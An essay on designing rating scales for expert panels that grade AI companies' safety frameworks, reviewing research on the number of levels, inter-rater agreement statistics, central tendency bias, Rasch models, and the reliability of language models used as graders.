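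Psychologists already favoured seven-point scales, and Miller remarked that Pollack's results made this intuition look fairly sound, "at least for pitch". His caution was sensible, because the limit applies to naming one simple quality on its own, and people with absolute pitch can name 50 or 60 notes. Listeners who could identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another got confused when the experimenter put all ten together, so the limit does not come from poor hearing.

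Even where the limit holds, extra levels don't necessarily do harm. Hake and Garner showed people a pointer in one of 5, 10, 20 or 50 positions. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and others only with the positions in use. Both groups transmitted about 3.25 bits, so the extra numbers neither increased nor reduced the information transmitted.

A company's safety work also has many sides, and judgements of several qualities convey more information than judgements of one. When Pollack and Lawrence Ficks varied six features of a sound, with five values each, listeners who rated every feature separately transmitted 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 sounds. Perfect answers would have transmitted 13.9 bits, so people judged each feature more coarsely than they could have alone. For grading, this suggests that six coarse marks on separate criteria can give readers much more information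 than one finely divided overall grade.

If merit and error are both normally distributed, a judgement carries ½ × log₂(1 + merit variance / error variance) bits. With a merit variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.49, one grader's judgement carries 0.8 bits, less than the 1 bit in a perfectly reliable yes-or-no answer. If the panel's seven graders make independent errors, their average carries about 2 bits, which is enough to sort companies into four groups. The organiser could reasonably let each grader use more than four levels, because finer marks make the average more accurate, but publishing the result in 13 grades is harder to defend.

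Percival Symonds had also arrived at seven levels in 1924, by a different method. A coarse scale is easier to use, so Symonds asked how much reliability a researcher should give up for that convenience. Pemberton's *A Technique For Determining the Optimum Rating Scale of Opinion Measures* quotes the answer, which was to accept a drop from .91 to .90 or an equally serious drop elsewhere on the range. To compare drops, Symonds used the coefficient of alienation, √(1 − r²), which measures how much of the error remains when one rating is used to predict another. On that measure, a drop from .91 to .90 is as serious as one from .721 to .70 or from .535 to .50.

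Symonds's rule gives a similar answer for one of the seven graders. Without rounding, and ignoring the ends of the scale, the grader's reliability would be .67, and the rule allows it to fall to about .65. Five levels give .64, which is too low, six are borderline, and seven are enough. But Symonds called the permitted loss, .01 at a reliability of .91, "arbitrary", and a researcher who allowed twice as much would accept five levels.

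Preston and Colman (2000) cite several later studies that favor seven levels. But Aguinis and colleagues cite Garner's 1960 work for the view that people can use as many as 20 levels, and J. P. Guilford's work for the view that they can use as many as 25.

Part of the disagreement is about what a scale is for. *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Responses* (Viswanathan and Sudman, 1992) distinguishes the levels people can reliably tell apart from the levels they normally think in. A shopper may think of breakfast cereals only as high or low in calories. Given five levels, the same shopper will spread the cereals over all five, perhaps consistently, even though the difference between a 4 and a 5 would never affect a purchase. The ratings are then more reliable, but conclusions about what matters to the shopper are less valid. Similarly, a grader could rate one company B+ and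 another B every time and still think that neither deserves more trust than the other. The paper also cites a suggestion that experts may make finer distinctions than novices, so results from students could understate how many levels a specialist in AI safety can tell apart.

### What the simulations assumed

The computer simulation that people cite most often to support using seven levels is weaker evidence than it looks. Simulations seem to offer a cleaner test because the researcher knows the true values and can change the number of levels while holding everything else constant.

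Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories*, simulated two raters marking 200 cases on scales of 2 to 100 levels. They fixed how often the raters gave exactly the same mark, at 30, 50, 60 or 70%, and how often one rater was the higher of the two when they differed. They ran each of the 241 resulting conditions 10,000 times. Two earlier simulations, with only 100 runs per condition, had found that reliability stopped improving at five levels. In the 1985 simulation, it rose most steeply between two and three levels and kept rising to seven. With 60% exact agreement, reliability was .54 at seven levels and .59 at 100.

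The difficulty is the fixed rate of exact agreement. Two people who match on 60% of cases when they have three levels won't match on 60% when they have 100. A simple formula also comes within .01 of both reported values. If the raters match on a share p of cases, use all k levels equally often, and scatter their disagreements evenly over every possible pair of unequal marks, then

reliability = 1 − (1 − p) × k / (k − 1)

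With p at 0.6, this gives .20 for two levels, .40 for three, .53 for seven and .60 for 100. The curve flattens because k / (k − 1) approaches 1, regardless of what raters can perceive. Under the formula, a rater who disagrees on a 100-level scale is also as likely to be 40 levels away as one. If we instead hold the quality of judgement fixed, which is more realistic, one of the seven graders has a reliability of .64 with five levels, .65 with seven and .67 with 13. This curve flattens even earlier because the grader's own error soon outweighs the rounding error.

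Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, simulated questionnaires instead of pairs of raters. Each questionnaire had 30 questions, correlated with one another at .2 to .9, with two to nine possible answers per question and 50 to 500 respondents. Reliability and validity both improved as the number of answers grew. They concluded that the best number was between four and seven, with little improvement from seven onwards.

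Their result is more relevant to a scorecard that adds up many criteria than to a single overall grade. When 30 criteria correlate with one another at .2, their total has a reliability of .88. Splitting each criterion at its average into yes or no lowers the correlations to .13, but the reliability of the total only falls to .82. A scorecard with dozens of yes-or-no indicators can therefore rank companies quite consistently. With only five criteria, the same split would lower the reliability of the total from .56 to .42.

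J. O. Ramsay's 1973 study is the other study commonly cited for seven levels. It examined how precisely ratings can locate the things people rate. Cicchetti and colleagues report its conclusion as seven levels but object to its sample size of about 40.

### Agreement statistics change with the scale

Organisers who want to show that their grades are trustworthy usually report how well the raters agreed. The simplest figure is percentage agreement, the share of cases that two raters put on the same level. Some of those matches would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa allows for this:

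kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each level. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Unweighted kappa treats a disagreement between a B and a C the same as one between an A and an F. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. With linear weights, the penalty is how many levels apart the two marks are, and with quadratic weights, it is the square of that number.

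Suppose two raters each rate 120 companies on a six-level scale, and each uses every level 20 times. They agree on 54 companies, differ by one level on 50 and differ by two on 16. The average squared difference is (50 × 1 + 16 × 4) / 120, or 0.95. Ratings matched by chance would average 5.83, so the quadratically weighted kappa is 1 − 0.95 / 5.83, or .84. The other rows of the table use the same ratings with neighbouring levels merged, in pairs to make three levels and in threes to make two.

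| Levels | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa | Kappa, linear weights | Kappa, quadratic weights | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | .70 | .70 | .70 | .70 |
| 3 | 70% | .55 | .66 | .78 | .72 |
| 6 | 45% | .34 | .65 | .84 | .72 |

The raters and their opinions are the same in every row. An organiser could impress readers by reporting 85% agreement on two levels or a kappa of .84 on six, or discredit the panel by reporting 45% agreement.

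Adding levels lowers percentage agreement because raters have more ways to differ slightly. Quadratic weights have the opposite effect because they penalize small differences less on a longer scale. A one-level difference receives a quarter of the maximum penalty on three levels and a twenty-fifth on six. *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories* (Brenner and Kliebsch, 1996) finds that quadratically weighted kappa should rise with the number of levels under a wide range of conditions, and that linearly weighted kappa is less sensitive to the number of levels. Under certain conditions, quadratically weighted kappa equals the intraclass correlation, the reliability measure that Cicchetti and colleagues used.

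Kendall's tau-b, in the last column, measures how consistently the two raters order pairs of companies, with an allowance for ties. Agresti (1976), in *The Effect of Category Choice on Some Ordinal Measures of Association*, divided two correlated normal variables into levels in different ways and compared several such statistics. Tau-b usually stayed closer than the others to its value for the ungrouped data. It is a good choice for comparing panels that used different scales, but it measures only order, not differences in severity.

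Central tendency bias distorts these figures too. If two graders each gave a C to eight companies out of ten, a B to one and a D to one, they would match on 66% of companies by chance (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). Percentage agreement would make them look better than the careful raters in the six-level row, who matched on 45%, but their kappa would be close to zero.

An organiser can avoid most of these problems by publishing the full table of one rater's marks against another's. Readers can then merge levels until two panels' scales match before comparing the panels.

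## Experiments that vary the number and labels of levels

Experiments suggest that people can judge as well on a finer scale as on a coarser one, up to about ten levels. The experiments support using seven levels rather than five less strongly than people often assume.

### Eleven scales for the same shops

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Everyone gave it an overall mark from 0 to 100 and then rated five features, such as the promptness of the service, on eleven scales in random order. Ten of the scales had 2 to 11 levels, with labels only at the ends ("very poor" and "very good"). For the eleventh, people wrote a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the whole questionnaire again.

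In the table, "retest" is the correlation between the two occasions. "Consistency" is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when the answers about the five features correlate more strongly. "Validity" is the correlation between a person's total for the five features and their overall mark. "Discrimination" is a t statistic comparing the totals of the third of people with the highest overall marks and the third with the lowest. The last three columns are people's ratings of the scales, out of 100, for ease, speed and how well they could express their feelings.

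| Levels | Retest | Consistency | Validity | Discrimination | Ease | Speed | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .88 | .81 | .83 | 19.2 | 79 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | .86 | .79 | .82 | 16.8 | 81 | 87 | 40 |
| 4 | .89 | .82 | .85 | 18.6 | 82 | 86 | 52 |
| 5 | .91 | .82 | .87 | 20.8 | 84 | 85 | 64 |
| 6 | .92 | .83 | .88 | 21.5 | 81 | 85 | 63 |
| 7 | .93 | .85 | .87 | 20.8 | 82 | 84 | 69 |
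| 8 | .94 | .85 | .87 | 22.2 | 82 | 83 | 69 |
| 9 | .94 | .85 | .89 | 23.7 | 81 | 82 | 73 |
| 10 | .93 | .85 | .87 | 22.3 | 83 | 83 | 76 |
| 11 | .92 | .86 | .88 | 23.0 | 77 | 78 | 73 |
| 101 | .90 | .85 | .89 | 23.4 | 74 | 71 | 79 |

Scales with two, three or four levels did worst on nearly every measure except speed. When people repeated their ratings two weeks later, their answers were most consistent on scales with eight or nine levels and a little less consistent on those with 11 or 101, perhaps because few people could reliably tell a 73 from a 78.

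Many of the differences could be due to chance. The two- and three-level scales were significantly less repeatable than those with six to ten levels, and the 101-level scale was less repeatable than those with eight or nine. But no difference in consistency or validity was statistically significant, and the only significant differences in discrimination were that the three-level scale did worse than the nine- and 101-level scales.

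Preston and Colman also correlated each person's rating of a feature on one scale with their combined rating of it on all the scales. The average correlation was .87 for two levels, .95 for five and .97 for seven. This test favours longer scales because most of the scales in the combined rating were long.

They recommend seven, nine or ten levels and think the popularity of five-level scales is less justified. Yet they found no significant difference between five levels and seven in any test of reliability, validity or discrimination. The clearest advantage of seven was that people felt better able to express themselves.

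In an earlier study, *Comparing Rating Scales of Different Lengths*, Colman, Norris and Preston (1997) found five- and seven-level scales nearly interchangeable. They had 227 people rate a feature of a shop, restaurant or transport company on both scales. The two ratings correlated at .92, and at .88 for a second feature. To convert a five-level rating to a seven-level one, they recommend multiplying by 1.47 and subtracting 0.40. Lining up the ends of the two scales gives almost the same rule, 1.5 times the rating minus 0.5. The midpoint of the five-level scale, 3, converts to about 4, the midpoint of the seven-level scale, so there is no sign that people used the extra levels to move away from the midpoint.

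### Why the studies disagree

In 1971, Matell and Jacoby compared scales of 2 to 19 levels and concluded that two levels could be enough. According to Preston and Colman, the results showed that reliability and validity did not depend on the number of levels, and that merging answers from longer scales into two or three levels would not have harmed either.

Later work is just as mixed. *How Many Scale Points Should I Include for Attitudinal Questions?* (Maitland, 2009) describes a review in which scales of five to seven levels were the most reliable. But when Alwin (2007) analysed more than 300 survey questions that people had answered repeatedly, scales with two levels were the most reliable, followed by those with four, five and nine, while those with six and seven were less reliable.

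These studies measure different things. Retest reliability depends on whether people give the same answer twice. Many people in an opinion poll are firmly for or against something, and on a two-level scale they repeat their answer as long as they stay on the same side. The two-level scale is less reliable when many people are near the boundary, because a slight change of mind flips the answer. For example, someone who thinks a restaurant is average but has to call it either "very poor" or "very good" could easily switch from one to the other.

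Internal consistency depends on how strongly answers to different questions correlate, so the halo effect can keep it high even on a coarse scale. In Preston and Colman's study, it was .85 with seven levels and .81 with two. If respondents had split their seven-level answers at the average, it should have dropped to about .73, assuming roughly normal answers. People who had to rate a shop's cleanliness as good or bad may have relied on their general impression of the shop. A panel that reports only internal consistency could therefore make a coarse scale look better than it is.

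A scale's measured validity depends on what its ratings are compared with. Preston and Colman compared people's ratings with another rating by the same people in the same questionnaire, so a passing mood could have raised both. They cite a stronger test by Hancock and Klockars (1991), who had objective measurements of the things people rated and found that ratings on nine-level scales tracked those measurements better than ratings on five-level scales.

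*Does the number of response options matter?* randomly assigned 1,358 undergraduates to answer a personality questionnaire on scales with 2 to 11 levels or by marking a point on a line. Scores from scales with two to five levels were less precise, but validity did not show the same pattern. Greater precision improves a score's predictions only if imprecision was limiting them. Adding levels to a scorecard of AI companies won't make it better at predicting their behaviour if its questions are the wrong ones.

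### Labels for every level

Preston and Colman labelled only the ends of their scales, which leaves raters to decide what a 6 out of 9 means. Weng (2004) tested whether that matters by giving 1,247 college students scales with three to nine levels and labelling either every level or only the ends. Scales with few levels were less reliable, especially on retest, and labelling every level tended to improve retest reliability. So a panel that adds levels without labelling them may gain less reliability than it hoped.

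Researchers disagree about how to word the ends of a scale. Maitland reports Saris and Gallhofer's view that up to 11 levels may be best, and that others mistake differences in how people express themselves for error. For example, one person says "terrible" where another says "not great", though they think the same. Saris and Gallhofer would fix the meaning of the ends with labels such as "completely disagree", whereas Berk advised softening them. An anchor that states a fact, such as "has published no safety framework", could serve both aims, because it means much the same to every rater and doesn't sound harsh.

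### Removing the midpoint

The argument for an odd number of levels is that some companies are middling, and raters need a way to record that. Without a midpoint, two raters with identical views may choose levels on opposite sides of the middle, which lowers their agreement without giving readers any useful information.

The case for an even number of levels is that it leaves no midpoint for people who have no view or don't want to give one. Most of those who answered "neither/nor" in Sturgis and colleagues' survey had no view.

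Alwin's analysis, as Maitland reports it, suggests that a midpoint reduces reliability most on very short scales. Scales with three levels were less reliable than those with two or four, but scales with five were not clearly less reliable than those with four or six. Among scales that run from nothing to a maximum, as most grades for AI companies do, those with four or five levels were more reliable than shorter or longer ones.

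Bradley, Peabody and colleagues (2015), in *Rating Scales in Survey Research*, make a much stronger case against the midpoint. They analysed answers from 1,595 first-year university students to 13 statements about academic readiness, on a five-level scale with "Not sure" in the middle. They then repeated the analysis with "Not sure" treated as a missing answer. On a well-behaved scale, each level is the most likely answer somewhere along the range, and the four remaining levels all met this standard only in the second analysis. They conclude that a neutral middle level distorts the data too badly for anyone to build meaningful measures from it.

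Bradley and colleagues' own figures don't support such a strong conclusion. With "Not sure" left in the middle, students' average readiness still rose at every step from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". Dropping the "Not sure" answers changed no statement's estimated difficulty by more than 0.11, on a range of 2.5. The researchers also recoded existing answers instead of giving some students a scale without a midpoint, so they could not see how unsure students would have answered if forced to choose.

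The midpoint's label may also contribute to the problem, since "Middle level" and "Sometimes" mostly passed the same check in Hernández and colleagues' study. A midpoint may therefore be worth keeping if its label has a definite meaning.

On a six-grade scale, which has no midpoint, a rater who doesn't know how to grade a company will probably still pick one of the middle two grades, and readers will take it for a mild verdict. A panel could check how often this happens with a follow-up question like the one Sturgis and colleagues used, asking everyone who gives a middle grade whether they think the company is middling or lack the evidence to judge.

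### More levels and the pull of other cases

A company's grade may depend on which other companies the rater has in mind, as range-frequency theory predicts. Parducci and Wedell (1986) tested whether this kind of effect depends on the number of levels on the scale. People rated the sizes of squares in sets where most were small or most were large. The same square got a higher rating in the mostly small set than in the mostly large one, but the difference was smaller when the scale had more levels.

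The mix of squares might influence ratings less on scales with more levels because raters want to be consistent. Suppose a set has many small squares and a few large ones. On a two-level scale, a rater who divides the range of sizes in half will call most of the squares small. A rater who tries to use both levels equally often will call half of them large, and will move the dividing line whenever the mix changes. With 100 levels and only a few sizes of square, using all the levels equally often would require giving identical squares many different marks, which people who want to be consistent avoid.

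Because companies differ and a grader usually marks each one only once, the grader can spread them over many levels without being inconsistent. Extra levels may therefore do less to protect a company's grade from the influence of the companies graded alongside it. In a related finding from questionnaires, Maitland reports that the influence of earlier questions on later answers weakens as the number of levels increases to about seven, then changes little. Concrete anchors address the problem more directly because they give the grader something besides the other companies to compare each company with.

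### Language models that answer "3"

Expert panels may not have time to read hundreds of pages about every company, so organisers have a reason to let a language model do some of the scoring. Researchers already use models widely to grade other models' output. They can also test a model more thoroughly than a person by having it score the same document dozens of times.

*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human reviewers on 58 journal articles from one department at the University of Sheffield. The department had rated the articles on four levels for internal purposes. In March 2025 the researchers gave the same articles to two versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with the assessors' instructions from Britain's national research assessment. Each model scored each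 article 30 times.

The human reviewers had given 20 of the articles a 1 or a 2. ChatGPT-4o, reading the full text, gave all 20 an average of at least 3. The three that the reviewers had given a 1 received averages of 3.03, 3.10 and 3.17. Gemini hardly distinguished between articles. Given PDFs, it answered 3 in 1,657 of 1,740 attempts (95%).

The scale had an even number of levels and therefore no midpoint, but the models' ratings still clustered at the second-highest level. In Saal and colleagues' terms, this is restricted range, not central tendency. It also looks like shrinkage towards an expected average. Staff had put these articles forward as their best work, and the human marks averaged about 2.8, so 3 was a good guess when the model could tell little about an article. Giving every article a 3 without reading it would have come within one level of the human mark on 55 of the 58. Anyone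 who reports how often a model comes "within one level" should report that baseline too.

Averaging the 30 attempts recovered some information. When a model usually answered 3 and occasionally 4, its average was slightly higher for some articles than for others, and ChatGPT's averages correlated moderately with the human marks. Langfeldt and colleagues therefore suggest using such scores only to rank articles. But the models did about as well from the title and abstract alone as from the full text, which the researchers take as evidence that the models were guessing quality rather than evaluating it.

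The written reviews suggest one reason for the high marks. Human reviewers sometimes said that a study mattered only in the place where it was conducted. The models' reviews mentioned such limits but still described the study as excellent. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that the models relied on the article's own account of its importance, while human reviewers applied the values of their field. A company's safety framework also presents the company favorably, and a grader needs outside knowledge to see what it omits.

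### Reluctance or confusion at the ends

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* had models rate 597 clock drawings by older adults, with about 100 at each of six levels from 0 to 5. GPT-5 often scored drawings at the ends of the scale one level too close to the middle, giving a 1 to 57 of the 97 that merited a 0 and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that merited a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly.

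The paper argues that this is a scoring habit and not a failure of perception, because GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that merited a 4. That seems to support the opposite conclusion, since GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that merited one. A rater who was merely reluctant to give a 5 would still save it for the best drawings. Reluctance fits the scores at the bottom of the scale better, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that merited it and to only two that merited a 1.

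Examples helped where the model seemed confused. When the researchers showed GPT-5 five scored drawings for each level, its accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on the best drawings but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. They also tried removing the medical language from the instructions, in case it was making the model cautious. Accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%, so the medical language had been helping.

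For governance documents, this suggests giving the model graded examples at every level, including the highest and lowest, and telling it what the grades are for. If no company has earned the top grade, the organiser may have to write examples of it.

### Specific requirements and numeric ranges

The largest study of model raters suggests that a list of specific requirements spreads scores out more than a long scale does. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, had four openly available models write treatment advice for 16 invented patients with diabetes. The models wrote some of the advice with reference documents, which should have improved it, and some without. The same models then scored all the advice on seven questions, such as whether it took account of side effects.

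In one method, the model gave a single score from 0 to 100 for each question, using general descriptions of the score bands. In the other, it received a list of what good advice for that patient had to contain and marked each item 0, 1 or 2. The researchers converted the total to a score out of 100.

With the single score, the average for every question was between 74 and 78, even though the models had 101 levels to choose from. With the list, the averages ranged from 27 to 66. The gap between advice written with and without the documents was 10 to 17 points using the single score and 20 to 72 using the list. The averages fell furthest on the question about cost, which depended on Korean insurance rules that the models were unlikely to know. For the same reason, a model grading a company on compliance with a particular law, or with the company's own earlier promises, would probably need to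 be given the text.

A wider gap doesn't prove that the marks were more accurate. Baek and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, and they attribute the wider gap to overlap between the listed items and the advice written from reference documents. One model's scores also varied about twice as much from run to run with the list, so some of the extra spread was noise. Because the list changed both the information and the way of answering, the study can't show which change mattered more.

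Other attempts to improve the scoring had less effect. Telling the models to be strict instead of lenient lowered scores by 1 to 4 points without the list and by 4 to 8 with it. Asking them to reason before scoring changed the result by less than 3 points. The choice of model mattered much more, since one of the four scored 13 points higher than another on average.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The items included pairs of sentences to compare for meaning, possibly offensive statements, and summaries. Agreement between the average person and the average model was .85 on the 0 to 5 scale, .81 on the 0 to 10 scale and .84 on the 0 to 100 scale. The measure of agreement was a version of the intraclass correlation that also counts differences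 in severity.

Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every range, so a rater could give a 3.7 out of 5. They therefore tested the effect of the numbers at the ends of the scale, not of granularity, and these figures are not evidence for fewer levels. The differences were also small, and the best range varied with the task. For answers to open-ended questions, agreement was highest on the 0 to 10 range, which did worst overall.

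Reliability depended much more on the type of task than on the range of the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the models' average score had a reliability of .97 for sentence similarity but .57 for summaries, compared with .93 for the students. Judging a safety framework is more like judging a summary than matching two sentences, so an organiser who reads that models are reliable raters should check which kind of task was tested.

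### Checks before a model grades a framework

Models can also be biased towards particular numbers, whatever those numbers mean. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that one model tended to give 4s. Changing the order of the rubric or the names of the scores had little effect on most models' overall score distributions, but including a reference answer with a score attached changed them substantially. Showing a model last year's grade, or another rater's, is therefore likely to affect the new one.

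*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a way to detect a model's preferences for particular numbers. The researcher asks for each judgement on a scale where high numbers are good and on one where they are bad, then reverses one set of scores so that the two can be compared. If the two versions disagree more than two runs of the same version do, the model is responding partly to the numbers and not just the descriptions.

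Averaging ratings from several models won't remove an error that the models share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives two examples. Models' ratings of an answer's wordiness correlated at .87 with its length, compared with .44 for human ratings. And when models rated another model's behaviour, their ratings tended to match how that model had described itself, while human ratings did not. If the second error carries over to companies, it is a serious fault in a grader of safety frameworks, which are largely companies' descriptions of themselves.

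Organisers can easily test for these problems. They can give the model an invented framework that plainly deserves the lowest grade and see whether it gets that grade. They can also cut a real framework down to its introduction. If the score hardly changes, the model was probably grading the tone rather than the substance. A padded version of the same framework would show whether length raises the score. Experts who haven't seen the model's scores should also grade a sample of the documents.

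Most of the models in these studies are older than the ones an organiser would use now, and newer models may do better. Because the published error rates come from different models, it is more important to run the tests on the model that will do the grading.

### From shoppers to expert panels

The human raters in the experiments were mostly students and consumers. They rated shops they had used, or their own personalities and study habits. They had no documents to read, and nobody was likely to complain about their answers. An expert who grades an AI company works from incomplete evidence and may have to defend the grade.

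Preston and Colman's measures of reliability also differ from the one a panel needs. Each person in their study rated a shop they had chosen themselves. Someone who always marks generously would have given high marks both times, and the retest correlation could not have separated that habit from a real difference between shops. When several experts grade the same company, that habit is error. Preston and Colman mention a study by Bendig (1954), which found that reliability between raters was about the same with three, five, seven and nine levels and lower with 11. This gives a panel little reason to use more than five.

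Expertise could change the result in either direction. Specialists may make finer distinctions than students, but they have much less evidence about companies than a shopper has about a shop, which makes fine distinctions harder to repeat. A panel could test this by having half its members give whole grades and the other half add pluses and minuses, then having everyone regrade the same documents a month later. A panel of only seven or eight members would need several rounds to learn much.

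## Records of trained raters, managers and country experts

Language examiners, managers and the academics who score countries on democracy have more at stake than students rating shops, and their organisations keep records of the marks. The records don't show what marks the cases deserved, so researchers can only compare each rater with others who marked the same or similar cases.

The easiest way to look for central tendency bias is to compare the spread of raters' marks. If one rater's marks have a much smaller standard deviation than everyone else's, that rater may be avoiding the ends of the scale. But the rater may also have had a batch of similar cases, or may bunch marks near the top instead of in the middle. Researchers can better distinguish these explanations with a statistical model that estimates the quality of the cases and the habits of the raters together.

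### Estimating raters and cases together

A widely used model of this sort, the many-facet Rasch model, dates from 1989. It gives the odds that a rater chooses a level and not the one below it:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − β − α − τₖ

- Pₖ is the chance of level k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the chance of the level below.
- θ is the quality of the case, such as a company.
- β is the difficulty of the criterion, which is high if few companies do well on it.
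- α is the rater's severity.
- τₖ is the threshold for level k.

When θ − β − α equals τₖ, the rater is equally likely to choose either level. When θ − β − α exceeds τₖ by 1, the rater is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the higher level as the lower one.

Every rater has the same thresholds in this model, so it allows for severe raters but not for cautious ones. In 2018 Jin and Wang added a number, ω, that stretches or squeezes each rater's thresholds:

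ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − β − α − ωτₖ

If ω is above 1, the outer thresholds move further out, so a company has to be better to get the top level and worse to get the bottom one. If ω is below 1, the rater gives the top and bottom levels more readily.

Suppose the thresholds on a scale from 0 to 4 are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Two invented raters, Sato and Novak, mark three companies on a criterion of average difficulty, and neither rater is severe or lenient. Sato's ω is 0.7, so his or her thresholds are −2.1, −0.7, 0.7 and 2.1. Novak's ω is 1.4, so Novak's thresholds are −4.2, −1.4, 1.4 and 4.2. The table gives the chance of each mark.

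| Company's quality | Rater | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sato | 0% | 0% | 3% | 28% | 69% | 3.66 |
| 3 | Novak | 0% | 0% | 13% | 66% | 20% | 3.06 |
| 0 | Sato | 3% | 23% | 47% | 23% | 3% | 2.00 |
| 0 | Novak | 0% | 16% | 67% | 16% | 0% | 2.00 |
| −3 | Sato | 69% | 28% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0.34 |
| −3 | Novak | 20% | 66% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0.94 |

Novak usually gives the strong company a 3 and the weak one a 1, while Sato usually gives them a 4 and a 0. Severity could not produce this pattern, because a severe rater would give all three companies lower scores.

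The method can identify a rater who is more cautious than the others, but not a panel whose members are all cautious. This limitation matters a great deal for small panels. An analyst has to fix a reference point, usually by setting the average ω to 1. If every rater stretched the thresholds equally, they would all get an ω of 1, and the analyst would conclude that the scale itself had wide middle levels. Three raters like Okafor, who gave six 3s out of eight, would all look normal.

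### Examiners of German

Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, applied Jin and Wang's model to a German language test for foreign applicants to German universities. The raters were language specialists whom the test's organisers had trained and continued to monitor, and they used a four-level scale. In one study, 18 raters marked 307 essays on three criteria, with two raters for each essay. In the other, 12 raters marked 206 essays on nine criteria, and most essays had only one rater.

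The estimates of ω ran from 0.69 to 1.44 in the larger group and from 0.80 to 1.32 in the smaller one. Severity was a weak predictor of caution, with a correlation of −.52 between the two in the larger group and close to zero in the smaller.

The number of these raters who had central tendency bias depends on the cut-off, and Eckes and Jin don't set one. Six of the 30 had an ω more than two standard errors above 1, but a cut-off that other researchers have used, based on a simpler index, would flag none of them.

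The rater with the highest estimate, 1.44, is not among the six. That rater gave only 60 marks, which averaged 4.5 out of 5, so the standard error was 0.30. Judged by raw spread alone, this rater would be the most cautious in either group. The model's result is inconclusive, probably because a rater who rarely uses the lower levels provides little evidence of where their lower thresholds are.

Allowing for caution changed the examinees' scores only slightly. Estimates with and without ω correlated above .99 in both studies. Examinees still moved an average of four places in the ranking of 307, and one moved 24. If a course had admitted the top 20 under the model that allowed for caution, three of them would have missed out under the model that ignored it.

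Four places out of 307 is equivalent to about a tenth of a place in a list of nine companies. The risk to a company is smaller still if every reviewer marks every company, because all the companies then have the same raters. A cautious reviewer's marks vary less than the others' and have less influence on the ranking. However, caution can make little visible difference to marks on a four-level scale, and Eckes and Jin note that Jin and Wang found a fairly strong effect on rankings with six levels.

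### Which warning signs work

Few organisers could fit Jin and Wang's model themselves. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, tested four simpler indices by simulating 25 raters whose ω they knew:

- **Raw spread** is the standard deviation of a rater's marks.
- **Threshold spread** comes from a version of the Rasch model that gives each rater separate thresholds. It is the standard deviation of those thresholds, and it is large for cautious raters.
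- **Residual correlation** starts from the marks that the ordinary model predicts. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual mark and correlates the difference with the prediction. Cautious raters mark strong cases lower than predicted and weak cases higher, so the correlation is negative. The cut-off that flags none of the 30 examiners is −.30 on this index.
- **Infit** is a weighted average of the squared gaps between actual and predicted marks, scaled so that its expected value is 1. Researchers have often taken a value below 0.75 as a sign of caution, on the reasoning that a cautious rater's marks are too predictable.

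The table shows how strongly each index correlated with the true ω. A good index has a correlation close to 1 or −1, with the same sign in every column.

| Index | 500 cases, 2 similar criteria | 1,000 cases, 4 similar criteria | 1,000 cases, 4 criteria of very unequal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold spread | .83 | .98 | .98 |
| Residual correlation | −.87 | −.95 | −.98 |
| Raw spread | −.84 | −.90 | −.96 |
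| Infit | −.81 | −.89 | .60 |

The effect of central tendency on infit reversed when some criteria were much harder than others. A cautious rater who gives a 2 on both an easy criterion and a hard one departs far from the predicted ratings, and so looks erratic. Criteria for AI companies can differ just as much in difficulty, since publishing a safety framework is far easier than showing that a model will stay under control. An organiser who relied on infit could therefore reprimand the wrong reviewers.

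Raw spread did surprisingly well for a measure that anyone can calculate in a spreadsheet. It requires each rater to have a representative set of cases, which a panel guarantees if every member marks every company.

Jin and Eckes also examined marks that 31 raters gave to 1,347 people in a speaking test. The raters used a four-level scale for some tasks and a three-level scale for others. Their threshold spreads on the two scales correlated at .57, which suggests that caution is partly a lasting habit of the rater. The correlation was .09 for infit and .76 for raw spread, though some of the latter may come from the raters marking the same speakers on both scales.

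These methods need many marks from each rater. Each simulated rater marked 40 or 80 cases and gave between 80 and 320 marks. With only 80 marks, threshold spread worked well in some runs and badly in others. The raters also have to overlap, directly or through other raters, or an analyst cannot tell a severe rater from one who had weak cases. The overlap can be small. In one of the German studies, all 12 raters marked the same ten essays, and Jin and Eckes cite a simulation in which detection still worked when only 5% of cases had two raters.

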